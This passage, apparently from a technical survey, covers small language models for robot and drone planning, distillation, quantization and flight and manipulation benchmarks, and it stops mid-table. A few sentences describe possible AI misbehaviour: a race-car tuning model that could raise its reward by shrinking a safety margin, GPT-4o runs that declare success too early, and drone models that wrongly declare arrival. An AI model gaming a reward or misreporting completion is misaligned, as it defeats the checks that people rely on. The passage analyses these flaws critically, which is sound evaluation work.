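
Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. IronLLM has no such mode because its developers wanted short answers and low delay. The Orin Nano can generate at most 78 tokens per second with a 16-bit model of this size, and at that speed 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take 13 seconds.

Qwen3-0.6B can run with or without thinking. On ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which many conditions must hold at once, it scores 3.8 without thinking and 29.0 with it. IronLLM scores 3.5. Simple orders will not expose this weakness, but orders that combine a battery limit, a closed corridor and a deadline might, so a planner's test set should include some. If the model fails them, a conventional scheduling program may be a better remedy than having the model write a longer answer.

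### On-policy distillation

After the general training, Yang and colleagues trained separate copies of the model to specialize in mathematics, code, instruction following, multiple-choice questions and open-ended questions. They then combined these specialists into one model by on-policy distillation.

In ordinary distillation, the "student" model learns to imitate texts that a "teacher" model has written. It gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes, although in use it will have to. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer, and the teacher for that subject computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The loss for a token is:

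loss = log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.06. The loss is 2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.9, the loss is −0.4, and training makes the token more likely. The average loss over many of the student's own answers estimates the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

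A student that only imitated would also copy the teacher's wrong answers. The developers therefore added a reward from programs that check the result, for instance by running the student's code against test cases:

total loss = distillation loss + λ × loss from checked results

The factor λ sets the weight of the checks. Over the first 10,000 training steps, the distillation loss fell from 1.59 to 0.14. This means the tokens the student chose were at first about five times as likely under the student as under the teacher, and by step 10,000 about 1.15 times as likely.

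Because this loss scores only what the student writes, it is a poor measure of which behaviors the student has lost. If the teacher answers an ambiguous order with a clarifying question one time in twenty, a student that never asks has a loss of only 0.05 at that point, and averaging over the whole answer makes it smaller still. Rare refusals can disappear in the same way. To check whether the student still asks, a developer has to sample many answers from both models to the same ambiguous orders and count the questions.

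Combining the specialists also had a cost that shows up in ordinary scores, at least for those who kept the specialists to compare with:

| Test | General model | Specialist | Combined model | Share of the specialist's gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 37.8 | 70.1 | 46.3 | 26% |
| MBPP (code) | 25.0 | 57.8 | 45.0 | 61% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 61.0 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 77% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 45.8 | 77.5 | 75.6 | 94% |

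The developers also tried combining the specialists by merging their parameters arithmetically, but this did worse on all 13 tests. A robot with one narrow job may not need a combined model, though. The code specialist is the same size as the combined model and should run at the same speed, and at 4 bits a board could hold both in about 0.65 GB. For a drone whose model writes small flight programs, three quarters of the gain in HumanEval seems a lot to give up for general conversation.

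### Distilling a robot planner

IronLLM's recipe produces a general assistant. Three other projects trained small models for particular robot jobs, and all of them got some of their training material from a much larger model:

| Project | Small model | What it writes | Training material | The larger model's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 3 billion parameters | steps of a plan | 1,000–3,200 synthetic examples per planner | GPT-4o invented the tasks and wrote the plans |
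| Ro-SLM | 8 billion | code for drones and ground vehicles | 492 pairs of instruction and code | GPT-5.1 wrote instructions and scored answers; o4-mini wrote code |
| RobotxR1 | 1.5 and 3 billion | settings for a controller | examples, then 750 steps of reinforcement learning | GPT-4o supplied the examples |

All of these models have at least a billion parameters. *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments* (2026) uses CodeT5, a family of code models with fewer than a billion. The training data, which paired commands with programs, came from ChatGPT and drone developers' code.

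*Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention* (Ravichandran, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) presents PRISM, a method for training a small model to replace a working planner that uses GPT-4o. It needs no simulator or hand-written examples. GPT-4o generates a place, described in text as a list of regions, objects and the connections between them, along with tasks that make sense there. PRISM hides part of the place from the planner. The planner chooses an action, PRISM reveals what the robot would have found, and the cycle repeats until the planner marks the task as done. PRISM then trains Llama-3.2-3B on the records of these runs.

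The team applied the method to three existing planners:

| Planner | Llama-3.2-3B before | After distillation | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPINE (mapping and exploring) | 13.5% | 92.0% | 98.1% |
| SayCan (moving blocks and bowls) | 10.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLM-Planner (household tasks) | 1.8% | 15.5% | 16.5% |

The paper's main claim is that the small model reaches over 93% of GPT-4o's performance. This is correct for all three planners, but the figure is relative to GPT-4o, and the household planner fails about five tasks out of six with either model. The SPINE result is more useful to robot builders because it comes from 45 tasks on real machines, ten of them on a drone with a Jetson Orin NX. Exploring on a vague order remained the hardest case, with the small model succeeding 75% of the time and GPT-4o 83%.

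On the ground robot, which carried a workstation graphics card, the small model was clearly faster than GPT-4o only when the network was slow. Over a wired connection, GPT-4o took 3.6 seconds to answer on average, and the small model's average was within 0.2 seconds of that. When the team added 200 ms of network delay, the small model was more than a second faster.

PRISM filters its training data by discarding every run in which GPT-4o didn't finish within a set number of steps. Without the filter, the small model completed five of eleven tasks instead of ten, because it copied GPT-4o's habit of repeating an action that wasn't working. A run in which GPT-4o declared success too early still goes into the training set, because it looks finished. Since the program has complete information about the invented place, a developer could replay a sample of the finished plans and check whether each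 one achieved its goal. Ravichandran and colleagues also expect the small model to inherit GPT-4o's weaknesses in safety.

The invented places are also limited because the program hides objects but, as the paper describes it, doesn't mislabel them. A real camera system will sometimes report a chair that isn't there. Adding wrong labels to the test data would show how a distilled planner handles these errors.

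### Planning and code for drones

*Ro-SLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to turn an instruction into a program for a drone. GPT-5.1 wrote 203 short instructions, and o4-mini wrote the matching code and corrected its own errors. A person had to help with 53 of the more complex tasks. GPT-5.1 then rephrased the instructions as people might say them on the job. This brought the set to 598 pairs of instructions and code, 492 of them for training.

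In a flight simulator, the trained model completed 97.7% of 44 basic tasks, which take one or two actions, and 70% of 20 advanced ones. Before training, it completed 9.1% and 5%. The much larger o4-mini reached 100% and 75% with a good prompt, and 90% on the advanced tasks when it could revise its code in several rounds. The gap between 70% and 75% is a single task, so it means little. On eight tasks with a small ground vehicle, a model trained the same way scored 75%, against 87.5% for o4-mini with revisions.

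A model trained on a narrow range of tasks can fail at easier tasks as well as harder ones. When Wang and colleagues trained only on simple tasks, the model completed 90.9% of the basic tasks and none of the advanced ones. When they trained only on complex tasks, it completed 75% of the advanced tasks and none of the basic ones, so it could fly a long pattern of squares but fail at a single move. Tested only on hard tasks, this model would have scored higher than the version with mixed training. Testers therefore need to include orders of every length, even the simplest.

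Removing the comments from the training code raised success on advanced tasks from 50% to 70%. A final stage of reinforcement learning, in which GPT-5.1 scored the small model's code, changed none of the success rates and raised the share of correct actions on advanced tasks by only 0.6 percentage points, so a team with little time could skip it.

Code that runs without an error can still send the drone somewhere it shouldn't go. *AeroEval* (2026) tested two checks on AI-written drone missions, one of the program and one of the simulated flight path. The program check alone led to a success rate of 44%, and the path check alone to 56%. The full system, which also has the model rewrite faulty programs, reached 88%. The checks caught different faults, such as misuse of the drone's commands in the program and wrong altitudes in the flight. Parts of *AeroEval* are language models, so a team may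 want to run it on the ground during testing rather than on the drone. *SLoSa*, by Xu and colleagues, goes further by combining the training of compact planners with formal verification.

### Learning from a simulator

A model that imitates has little chance of surpassing its teacher. Boyle, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *RobotxR1*, let a simulator supply the feedback instead. Their robot is a race car at one tenth of full size. The language model doesn't steer it. A conventional program, called a model predictive controller, repeatedly looks for the steering and speed that minimise a cost:

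cost = q₁ × (distance from the racing line)² + q₂ × (speed error)² + q₃ × (heading error)² + a penalty for abrupt control

The language model receives an order such as "Drive at 1.83 m/s as closely as possible" and writes new values for the weights and some of the controller's limits. After a first stage of imitation, training goes on in a closed loop. The model proposes settings, the simulated car drives a lap with them, and the program computes a reward:

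reward = (error with default settings − error with the model's settings) ÷ error with default settings

If the new settings halve the error, the reward is 0.5. The lowest possible reward is −4. The model also receives smaller rewards for a readable answer and valid settings. Training the 3-billion-parameter model took about a day on one consumer graphics card.

This model scored 63.3% on how well the car's behaviour followed the orders, compared with 58.5% for GPT-4o. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 20.2 points over imitation alone. The cars had trained on a plain circle but were tested on a complicated track, which makes the result more convincing. This is good evidence that practice can make up for a model's small size, though only for one narrow job in which a conventional controller does the driving.

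The reward measures only the error for the requested behaviour, even though the language model can change the speed limits and the safety margin at the edge of the track. If a smaller margin helps the car hold 1.83 m/s, the model is rewarded as much for cutting it as for holding that speed any other way. An engineer should log the margin in every test lap and, better still, prevent the model from changing it.

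Boyle and colleagues also trained the models to judge whether the car was doing what the person had asked, using recorded drives instead of a live simulation. Accuracy rose from 47.1% to 82.8% for the smaller model and from 61.2% to 86.8% for the larger. But the test pairs each of eight questions with 200 drives, of which only 25 were recorded to show the behaviour in question. If the eight behaviours never overlapped, a program that always answered "no" would be right 87.5% of the time, though some probably do overlap, which would lower that figure. Separate error rates for "yes" and "no" are therefore needed, in addition to accuracy, to show whether the models can recognise when the car complies.

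### Quantization, measured in movements

Quantization rounds each parameter to one of a few evenly spaced values:

stored integer = parameter ÷ scale, rounded to the nearest whole number

Four bits can represent 16 integers, from −8 to 7. If the largest parameter in a group is 0.7, a scale of 0.1 works well. A parameter of 0.23 is stored as 2, and the computer later reads it as 0.2. But if the group also contains an outlier of 7.0, the scale has to rise to 1, and the 0.23 becomes 0. Much research on quantizing language models therefore deals with outliers. A developer can round the parameters of a finished model using a few sample inputs, or simulate the rounding during training so that the parameters adapt to it. The second method takes more computing.

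Damage from quantization is usually measured by how well the model still predicts text. For a planner, this has the same weakness as counting matching tokens. It is a poor measure for a VLA, because the output goes to the motors. A small error often leaves text unchanged, since the most likely token stays the most likely, but any error in a movement value changes how the arm moves. The next camera image then shows a slightly different scene, and errors can build up. If each movement were 1 mm off in the same direction and nothing corrected it, a robot making 30 movements per second would be 3 cm off after one second. Errors of that size were enough to spoil the handover in the tape task.

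Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *QVLA*, a different team from SLoSa's, therefore measure the damage in movements. They quantize one channel (a row in a layer's table of parameters), leave everything else at full precision, and compute:

sensitivity = average of (movement with the quantized channel − original movement)²

A second version adds up the deviations over a whole task and correlates better with success. The method starts with every channel at 16 bits and lowers the least sensitive ones to 8, 4, 2 or 0 bits until the model fits in the available memory. Lowering a channel to 0 bits removes it, so the method also prunes the model.

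The parts of a VLA differed widely in how well they tolerated quantization. The vision part tolerated it best, and the language backbone was more fragile. The part that passes image information to the language model and the part that produces the movements were the most sensitive, and quantizing them aggressively could ruin the robot's performance. Because these two parts are small, quantizing them as much as the rest saves very little memory but creates most of the risk.

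On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the method cut the memory of a version of OpenVLA to 29.2% of the original, an average of about 4.7 bits per parameter, and kept 98.9% of its performance. The result was 22.6% better than with SmoothQuant, a method designed for language models. The model ran only 1.49 times as fast, another sign that reducing memory doesn't increase speed proportionally.

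How important each channel looks depends on the sample inputs. A channel that matters only when the gripper has dropped something, or when the light is poor, hardly affects the average and may get 0 bits. The method also tests channels one at a time, so it can miss errors that become serious in combination. Repeating the measurement on recordings of failed grasps and recoveries would reveal the neglected channels. An average of 98.9% can also hide a task that the robot can no longer do, which a table of results for each task would show.

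Ro-SLM, a distilled planner, needs about 16 GB of memory, so an 8 GB drone computer could hold it only after quantization. Its 70% score on advanced tasks came from the 16 GB version and may not hold at 4 bits, so a team that quantizes it has to repeat all the flight tests.

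## Testing planning, instruction following and flight tasks

Flight tests are slow and can wreck the aircraft, so developers usually start with standard text tests, which need no robot. The scores help them choose a model to use without further training, but are a much poorer guide once someone has trained the model for a particular job.

### General tests of sub-billion models

Yang and colleagues compared IronLLM with four other models of up to about a billion parameters. In these results every model answers directly, without a thinking mode:

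| Test | IronLLM-0.6B | Qwen3-0.6B | LFM2-700M | Qwen3.5-0.8B | MiniCPM5-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (simple instructions) | 75.6 | 56.6 | 62.9 | 45.3 | 70.4 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 78.6 | 61.8 | 52.5 | 49.4 | 67.6 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar constraints) | 18.0 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 15.7 | 32.3 |
| Multi-IF (three turns) | 36.3 | 30.7 | 26.7 | 21.8 | 30.2 |
| BFCL v3 (function calls) | 49.4 | 47.9 | 37.7 | 38.8 | 41.3 |
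| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 3.5 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. A robot's planner needs this skill because other software has to read its output. A typical failure would be a correct plan inside a polite sentence that the software can't process. GSM8K problems take a few steps of arithmetic, the kind needed to work out whether a battery will last for six more shelves at two minutes each. IronLLM has the highest score in the table on both tests.

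IFBench uses the same kind of checkable instruction, but with constraints that a model is unlikely to have seen in training, and IronLLM's score drops to 18.0. Its training probably explains part of the drop. The specialist model for following instructions was trained with a program that rewarded it for each constraint it satisfied on language, length and format, and IFEval tests much the same constraints. MiniCPM5-1B scores slightly lower than IronLLM on IFEval but almost twice as high on IFBench, so a high IFEval score is weak evidence that a model can handle new kinds of constraint. A drone whose model can't handle them might be asked to photograph every second pallet in a warehouse, starting from the back, and plan to photograph them all.

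Multi-IF adds an instruction in each of three turns, and the earlier ones still apply. A robot that stops following earlier instructions might accept the order "stay below two metres", carry out the next task correctly and then climb to three metres during the one after. The test covers eight languages, but IronLLM's developers concentrated on Chinese and English, so the model may well score higher in those two than its overall 36.3.

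Of the six tests, function calling is the closest to a planner's real work. The model has to choose a function from a list and fill in its arguments, much as a planner chooses a robot skill and gives it a target. A planner that fails at this could choose the right skill but give the wrong shelf number, or order a take-off when the person had only asked a question. No model in the comparison reaches 50 on this test, even with thinking switched on. Every model scores below 4 on ZebraLogic, so none is suited to scheduling under several conditions at once.

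### Choosing from a list of actions

Researchers can also test a model's flight decisions with multiple-choice questions. Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026), in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, ran small models on 2,000 such questions. One describes a fixed-wing drone searching near an airport in a crosswind, with poor satellite positioning and a 30% battery reserve. Two of the seven possible actions break the altitude limits, and others, such as returning at once, are plausible but wrong. The correct answer is to descend to 60 m and adjust the spacing of the search lines.

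Random guessing would score 14.3%, and always answering C would score 25.3%. Three ordinary language models with under a billion parameters scored lower than always answering C would. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 20.0% at 16 bits and 14.0% at 4 bits, and two SmolLM2 models scored 12.6% and 5.1%. All three models are older than IronLLM, which the study didn't include.

Another kind of small model, the structured decision model, did far better. It returns a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. GLiDE 0.4B scored 66.3%, about the same as a 4-bit Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and GLiDE 0.8B scored 73.2%. The best large model in the benchmark's original evaluation, with 235 billion parameters, scored 83.6%. Michelson and colleagues did not train the models on these questions, but the models' publishers may have trained on some of them, since the benchmark is public.

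This is good evidence that a model with under a billion parameters can make sensible mission decisions when it only has to choose from a list of options. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the model and how much from the answer format, because the ordinary models had to write their answer as a single letter. Someone also has to supply a list that contains a good option, which is a large part of planning. Neither GLiDE model ran on the drone-sized Qualcomm board in the study, because the board's software or the conversion tools didn't support them.

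Even when a model runs on the board, its answers there can differ from those it gives on another computer. LFM2 2.6B scored 69.3% on a desktop Mac and 68.3% on the board, using the same 4-bit file. But 224 of its 1,999 answers differed between the two machines, and the differences were the same each time the researchers repeated a sample of the questions. A developer who tested only on the Mac would get nearly the right average score but see a different decision from the drone's on about one question in nine. The board also took a median of 6.3 seconds per answer.

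### Training a planner on formal problems

A plan is harder to test than a single choice because each step must be possible after the earlier ones. In SLoSa, Xu and colleagues trained and tested small planners on problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem lists the objects, the starting state, the goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which change the state. For instance, picking up a block requires an empty gripper and nothing on top of the block.

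The problems came from four standard domains: stacking blocks, ferrying loads, carrying objects with grippers, and tightening nuts with spanners. Each problem also had a safety constraint, which could fix the order of events, require a safe intermediate state or an inspection, or forbid a resource. To make sure the constraint mattered, the researchers first had a conventional planning program solve the problem without it. They then added a constraint that this plan violated, and kept the problem only if another plan could satisfy the constraint. For example, if the original plan tightened nut 2 first, the constraint might require tightening nut 1 first.

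A conventional program, the verifier, checks each plan in a fixed order and stops at the first failure:

1. **Format error:** the program can't read the plan, or the plan names an unknown action or object.
2. **Precondition violation:** a step is impossible when the robot reaches it.
3. **Safety violation:** the robot could carry out the plan, but it breaks the constraint.
4. **Goal failure:** the plan is possible and safe but doesn't reach the goal.
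5. **Success:** the plan passes every check.

This order makes a low rate of safety violations easy to misread. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, had a rate of 0.5%, but 73% of its plans failed on preconditions and so never reached the safety check.

Training had two stages. In supervised training, the model learned to imitate verified plans for 1,000 prompts, half of them in PDDL and half in English produced from templates. It then practised on 1,000 prompts from other problems. For each prompt it wrote four plans, and the verifier gave each one a reward: 1 for success, −1 for a format error, and something in between for the other failures. A precondition violation earned −0.9 to −0.7, a safety violation −0.6 to −0.4, and a goal failure −0.3 to −0.1. The position within the range depended on how far the plan got:

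progress = (steps needed from the start − steps still needed) ÷ (steps needed from the start + steps still needed)

reward = bottom of range + (top − bottom) × (progress + 1) ÷ 2

If the shortest route to the goal takes 10 steps and a plan breaks the safety constraint when 4 steps remain, progress is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43, and the reward is −0.46. Training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then makes plans with above-average rewards in their group of four more likely and the others less likely.

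The model learns nothing from a group if all four plans earn the same reward. Before training, 98.5% of Qwen3-4B's plans had format errors, so all four rewards would have been −1 in most groups. That is a good reason to start with imitation.

The results on 200 test prompts were:

| Model | Directly prompted | After supervised training | After practice with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
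| Llama-8B | 0% | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.0% | – | – |

The Qwen models scored zero mostly because they didn't write their plans in the required format, so the jump to 59.0% reflects learning the format as well as learning to plan. The second stage is easier to interpret. Qwen3-4B gained 11.5 percentage points, and its precondition violations fell by the same amount, from 36.5% to 25.0%, because it learned through practice which actions were possible at each step.

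The small models were trained on a thousand worked plans from the same four domains and a thousand more prompts, while the frontier models had no such training, so the results don't show that a 4-billion-parameter model plans better than a frontier model. All the models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which takes away one of a large model's main strengths. A fair comparison of sizes would give every model the same training. The closest to that here is the comparison among the three small models, in which the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4-billion one by 11 plans in 200, a difference that could be chance.

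The study does show that training on the task can matter more than a very large difference in size. In a second example, Li and colleagues report that Athena-Brain-8B beat the much larger Qwen3-Max in their simulated museums and supermarkets, where only Athena had trained.

Neither result shows that the trained models would work in a new domain. SLoSa's test problems were new, but they came from the same four domains as the training problems. A conventional planner can also solve such problems and guarantee that the plan meets the written constraints, although two such planners ran out of time on many of the larger block-stacking problems. The main reason to use a language model is that people give orders in ordinary words, but SLoSa's English prompts came from templates, so how well it would handle the way people talk is unknown.

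Xu and colleagues also tested which training examples taught Qwen3-4B to respect constraints. They trained three versions by imitation alone, on equally large sets of correct plans:

| Training examples | Plans that reached the goal | Share of those that broke a constraint | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 17.5% | 80.0% | 3.5% |
| Constraints, half of which changed the plan | 56.0% | 5.4% | 53.0% |
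| Only constraints that changed the plan | 59.5% | 0.8% | 59.0% |

The difference between the first row and the others is large and convincing. The advantage of the third set over the second is less certain, because the 0.8% in the last row is one plan out of 119 and the 5.4% is six out of 112. That advantage is plausible, though, because if no-fly zones never lie across the direct route in training, a model can ignore them all and still reproduce every example correctly.

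About a quarter of the plans from the fully trained models still fail, so Xu and colleagues keep the verifier in place during operation.

### Flying to a target and declaring arrival

A drone's model also has to interpret images, act before the scene changes and recognise when it has finished. Park and colleagues tested all three abilities in the DroneCATS benchmark (short for commanding, approaching, tracking and searching). Its four single-drone tasks vary whether the target starts in view or behind the drone, and whether it moves. Moving targets are slow, at 0.3 m/s outdoors and 0.15 m/s indoors.

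Each model flew 80 simulated episodes twice. To succeed, it had to output "finished" while the target was visible and within 5 m, or 2.5 m indoors. Flying past the target didn't count. Five of the ten models also flew a real drone indoors, 20 times each:

| Model | Came within range, simulation | Succeeded, simulation | Time per step | Succeeded, real flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 72.5% | 64.4% | 3.5 s | 45% |
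| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 55.0% | 1.4 s | not flown |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51.2% | 46.2% | 2.9 s | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.1% | 21.2% | 1.4 s | 10% |
| Cosmos3-Edge (2 billion) | 26.2% | 0% | 0.6 s | 0% |
| Cosmos3-Edge, fine-tuned | 32.5% | 31.2% | 0.6 s | 55% |

The smaller open models often failed at the last step, declaring that they had arrived. Qwen3.5-9B reached the target almost as often as the frontier models but declared arrival in only a third of those episodes. Cosmos3-Edge never declared arrival. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Cosmos3-Edge on examples made from public photographs with depth measurements. They labelled an image "finished" if the target was within 5 m, filled at least 5% of the picture and reached into its lower third. The fine-tuned model declared arrival nearly every time it reached the target, but its navigation remained weak, and it didn't reach the target much more often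 than before.

The success rates also don't penalise false declarations of arrival. An episode counts as a success if the model correctly declares "finished" once, however many wrong declarations came before. The fine-tuned model declared arrival about 12 times per simulated episode, and in one episode it did so 16 m from the target, which was out of view. During the real flights, an observer judged each declaration and could let the drone carry on after a wrong one. A delivery drone that released its parcel at the first "finished" would succeed less often than the rates in the table.

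In real flight, the small fine-tuned model succeeded in 11 of 20 flights and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 9, which is not a meaningful difference, but each did better on a different task. With still targets, Gemini succeeded in nine of ten flights and the small model in six. With moving targets, the small model succeeded in five of ten, Claude Opus 5 in two and Gemini in none.

Speed is the likely reason. Park and colleagues repeated the test in a second simulator that ran about eleven times slower than real time, so a slow answer mattered little. The fine-tuned model's success rate fell to 18% there, while Gemini's reached 75%. The images also looked different, which may explain some of the change. A simulator that doesn't run in real time can therefore reverse the choice between a small model and a large one. The real flights used a DJI Tello, which takes its commands over Wi-Fi, so they tested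 a small model but not an onboard computer.

Fine-tuning also made the model worse at commanding other drones. In the commanding tasks, one model sends written orders to four drones, each piloted by another model. The original Cosmos3-Edge succeeded as commander in 10 of 30 episodes, and the fine-tuned version succeeded in one. The fine-tuned version usually failed because it sent a single order to the whole fleet. Its average on eight general image tests rose from 71.5 to 72.6, so a developer who checked only that average would have missed the decline, but its IFEval score fell from 68.4 to 55.6.

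The frontier models were much better commanders. In the hardest task, the drones had to find three numbers, and the commander had to add them and send a drone down the corridor marked with the sum. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 80% of episodes, and no other model succeeded in more than 40%.

SysBench is a general test of how well a model follows rules set out before a conversation starts. The drone's rule for "finished" is also given at that point. Among the nine models without drone training, the ranking on SysBench closely matched the ranking by share of arrivals declared (a correlation of 0.95). The fine-tuned model had the lowest SysBench score but declared almost every arrival.

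### Other flight tests

A drone can fail its mission even when its language model produces valid commands. *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (Lim, Khor and colleagues, 2025), an early study, paired language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with separate image models. Three of the four language models produced valid commands every time, yet no pairing completed more than 8 of 20 simulated missions. Some flights stopped short of the 0.5 m target radius or overshot it. The study also counted any "yes" or "no" from an image model as valid, even if the answer was wrong about whether the object was there.

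*OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for using a language backbone with under a billion parameters. Its VLA combines Qwen3.5-0.8B with a 0.2-billion-parameter part that produces movements, and runs ten times a second entirely on a drone's Jetson Orin NX. Trained only on simulated flights, it succeeded in 53.3% of 300 real flights at 10 sites. The backbone had scored lower than IronLLM on all six text tests above, but those scores would have been a poor reason to reject it.

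In simulation, OpenFlyV2 succeeded in 63.3% of episodes in familiar environments and 51.3% in unfamiliar ones. Success meant stopping within 25 m of the goal without a collision, which is close enough to survey a building but not to land on a doorstep. Only 31 of the roughly 440 failures involved a collision, and in most failures the drone ended up in the wrong place.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments*, report a much higher overall success rate, 92.7%, for their system VLN-AR. A vision-language model on the drone chooses where to go, and a conventional planner running at over 200 Hz works out a path around obstacles. Splitting the work this way probably helps, but the tasks differ too much from OpenFlyV2's to tell how much by comparing the two rates.

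*UAV-Flow++* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests short manoeuvres, such as passing an object on a given side. Practice in a simulator raised the success rate from 75.6% to 93.2%. The 273 test episodes took place in the same simulated campus as the training flights, so the result does not show how well the model would perform in new places. The paper presents its real flights only as examples, and the model ran on a ground station during them.

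Three further systems ran on a Jetson Orin NX in real flight, but their papers report less evidence of performance. *VLA-AN* (2025) describes its real-world success rates as comparable to those in simulation. *OnFly* (2026) shows four real-world tasks, including following a pedestrian. *VLN on the Fly* (2026) covers 15 indoor flights in which a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, which a drone in normal use would have to estimate itself. *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments*, which uses the smaller CodeT5 model, leaves tests on real aircraft to future work.

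| System | Where the model ran in real flight | Simulation | Real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues' agent | ground workstation | at most 40% of 20 missions per pairing | demonstration |
| OpenFlyV2 | onboard | 60.0% of 1,100 episodes | 53.3% of 300 flights |
| UAV-Flow++ | ground station | 93.2% of 273 episodes | examples |
| DroneCATS, fine-tuned model | off the drone | 31.2% of 160 runs | 55% of 20 flights |

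### Building a test set from the robot's own job

None of these benchmarks can replace a test of the job the robot will do. Take a drone that checks stock in a warehouse. A team could build its test set as follows:

1. **Collect real orders.** Ask the people who will use the drone what they would tell it, and keep their wording. Include one-step orders, vague ones, corrections halfway through a task, and questions that need an answer but no flight.

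2. **Define success so that a program or observer can check it.** For "see whether bay 14 is empty", the drone might have to stop within 2 m of bay 14, have it in view, report correctly and declare that it has finished. Count every false declaration as well as the final outcome.

3. **Write orders in pairs.** Give the same order with and without a restriction that changes the correct plan, such as a closed aisle on the shortest route. Put some restrictions several turns before the order they affect, and include kinds of restriction that the training data lack.

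4. **Check safety separately from success.** SLoSa's verifier stops at the first failure. For a test report, also check whether the steps before an impossible one broke a restriction, because a drone without a verifier might have flown them.

5. **Keep whole places and problems out of training.** Rewording a training order doesn't make it a new test. Reserve some aisles, layouts and tasks for testing only. Then fix the questions, correct answers, token limits and scoring rules before comparing any models, as Michelson and colleagues recommend.

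6. **Include simple competitors.** Run a program that always gives the most common answer, and a conventional planner with a fixed menu of orders. If the menu does as well as the language model, it is probably the better choice. If a larger model is in the comparison, give it the same training or at least the same examples.

7. **Test the final version on the drone's own computer.** Use the quantized file, with the cameras and mapping software running. Compare individual answers with those from the desktop, and count an answer that arrives too late as a failure.

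8. **Fly in a simulator at real speed, then for real.** Add the measured delay to the simulation. Report simulated and real results separately, along with where the model ran and how often a person had to step in.

9. **Repeat the whole set after every change.** A new round of fine-tuning can improve flying and ruin something else, so the repeat has to include the easy orders and the tasks that the change was not supposed to affect.

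## Testing manipulation under changed conditions

Nearly every developer of a VLA for robot arms reports a score on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm handles household objects. In 2026 two teams removed most of the language backbone from such a model, retrained what was left, and got almost the same LIBERO score. When they varied the camera position, the wording of the instruction and other conditions, the smaller models did much worse than the original. This gap matters to anyone choosing a compressed VLA, because the LIBERO score is the figure most likely to come with the model.

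### How close LIBERO is to its training data

*LIBERO* (2023) introduced a benchmark for studying how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. VLA developers mostly use a fixed set of 40 of its tasks, in four suites of ten. The layout varies in the Spatial suite, and the objects vary in the Object suite. All the tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so they differ only in the instruction. The Long suite has tasks with several stages. Developers usually train a model on demonstrations of these tasks and then test it on the same ones.

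*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found almost no difference between the training and test sets. The instruction, objects, surroundings and goal stay the same, and only the objects' starting positions shift, by amounts too small to notice. A model can therefore score well by repeating memorised movements.

Some models seem to work this way. In one task, the arm puts a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed the gripper on nothing. When they put a tin of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. It also fetched the dressing when given the nonsense instruction "fdsgfdsgsd". A humanoid with this fault might reach for a cup's usual place while a person's hand is there.

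LIBERO-PRO makes larger changes to the objects, their positions, the instructions, the goals and the surroundings. OpenVLA and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, failed every time once an object was moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator. π0.5 handled shifts of up to about 0.4 units.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, built a larger benchmark of 10,030 tasks, which alters the LIBERO tasks in seven ways:

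- **camera:** farther away (up to twice the distance), moved around the scene or turned
- **starting pose:** the arm's joints begin at different angles
- **wording:** a language model rewrites the order, for example by adding chatter or describing an object indirectly
- **lighting:** different colour, direction, highlights or shadows
- **background:** different textures on the walls, table or floor
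- **sensor noise:** blurred or distorted images
- **layout:** extra objects, or the target in a different place

The models of 2025 did badly under changed conditions. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 97.1% of the original tasks, but in only 59.7% with a changed camera and 37.2% with a changed starting pose. Rewording the instructions reduced success less, and Fei and colleagues suspected that the model was hardly using them. Its score on the Object suite barely changed when they left the instruction blank. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero because the arm usually kept fetching the original one.

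Newer models are much more robust. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a score of 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points higher than π0.5. Because uncompressed models now score this well, researchers can use LIBERO-Plus to measure how much robustness compression removes.

### Removing whole blocks

Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Drop-Then-Recovery*, removed transformer blocks, the layers that make up each part of a VLA, and then retrained the smaller model. They gave the full model the same number of training steps, after which π0.5 scored 91.7% on LIBERO. At first they used a crude rule, removing either every second block or all but the first and last:

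| Part of π0.5 that lost blocks | Half removed | All but two removed |
|---|---|---|
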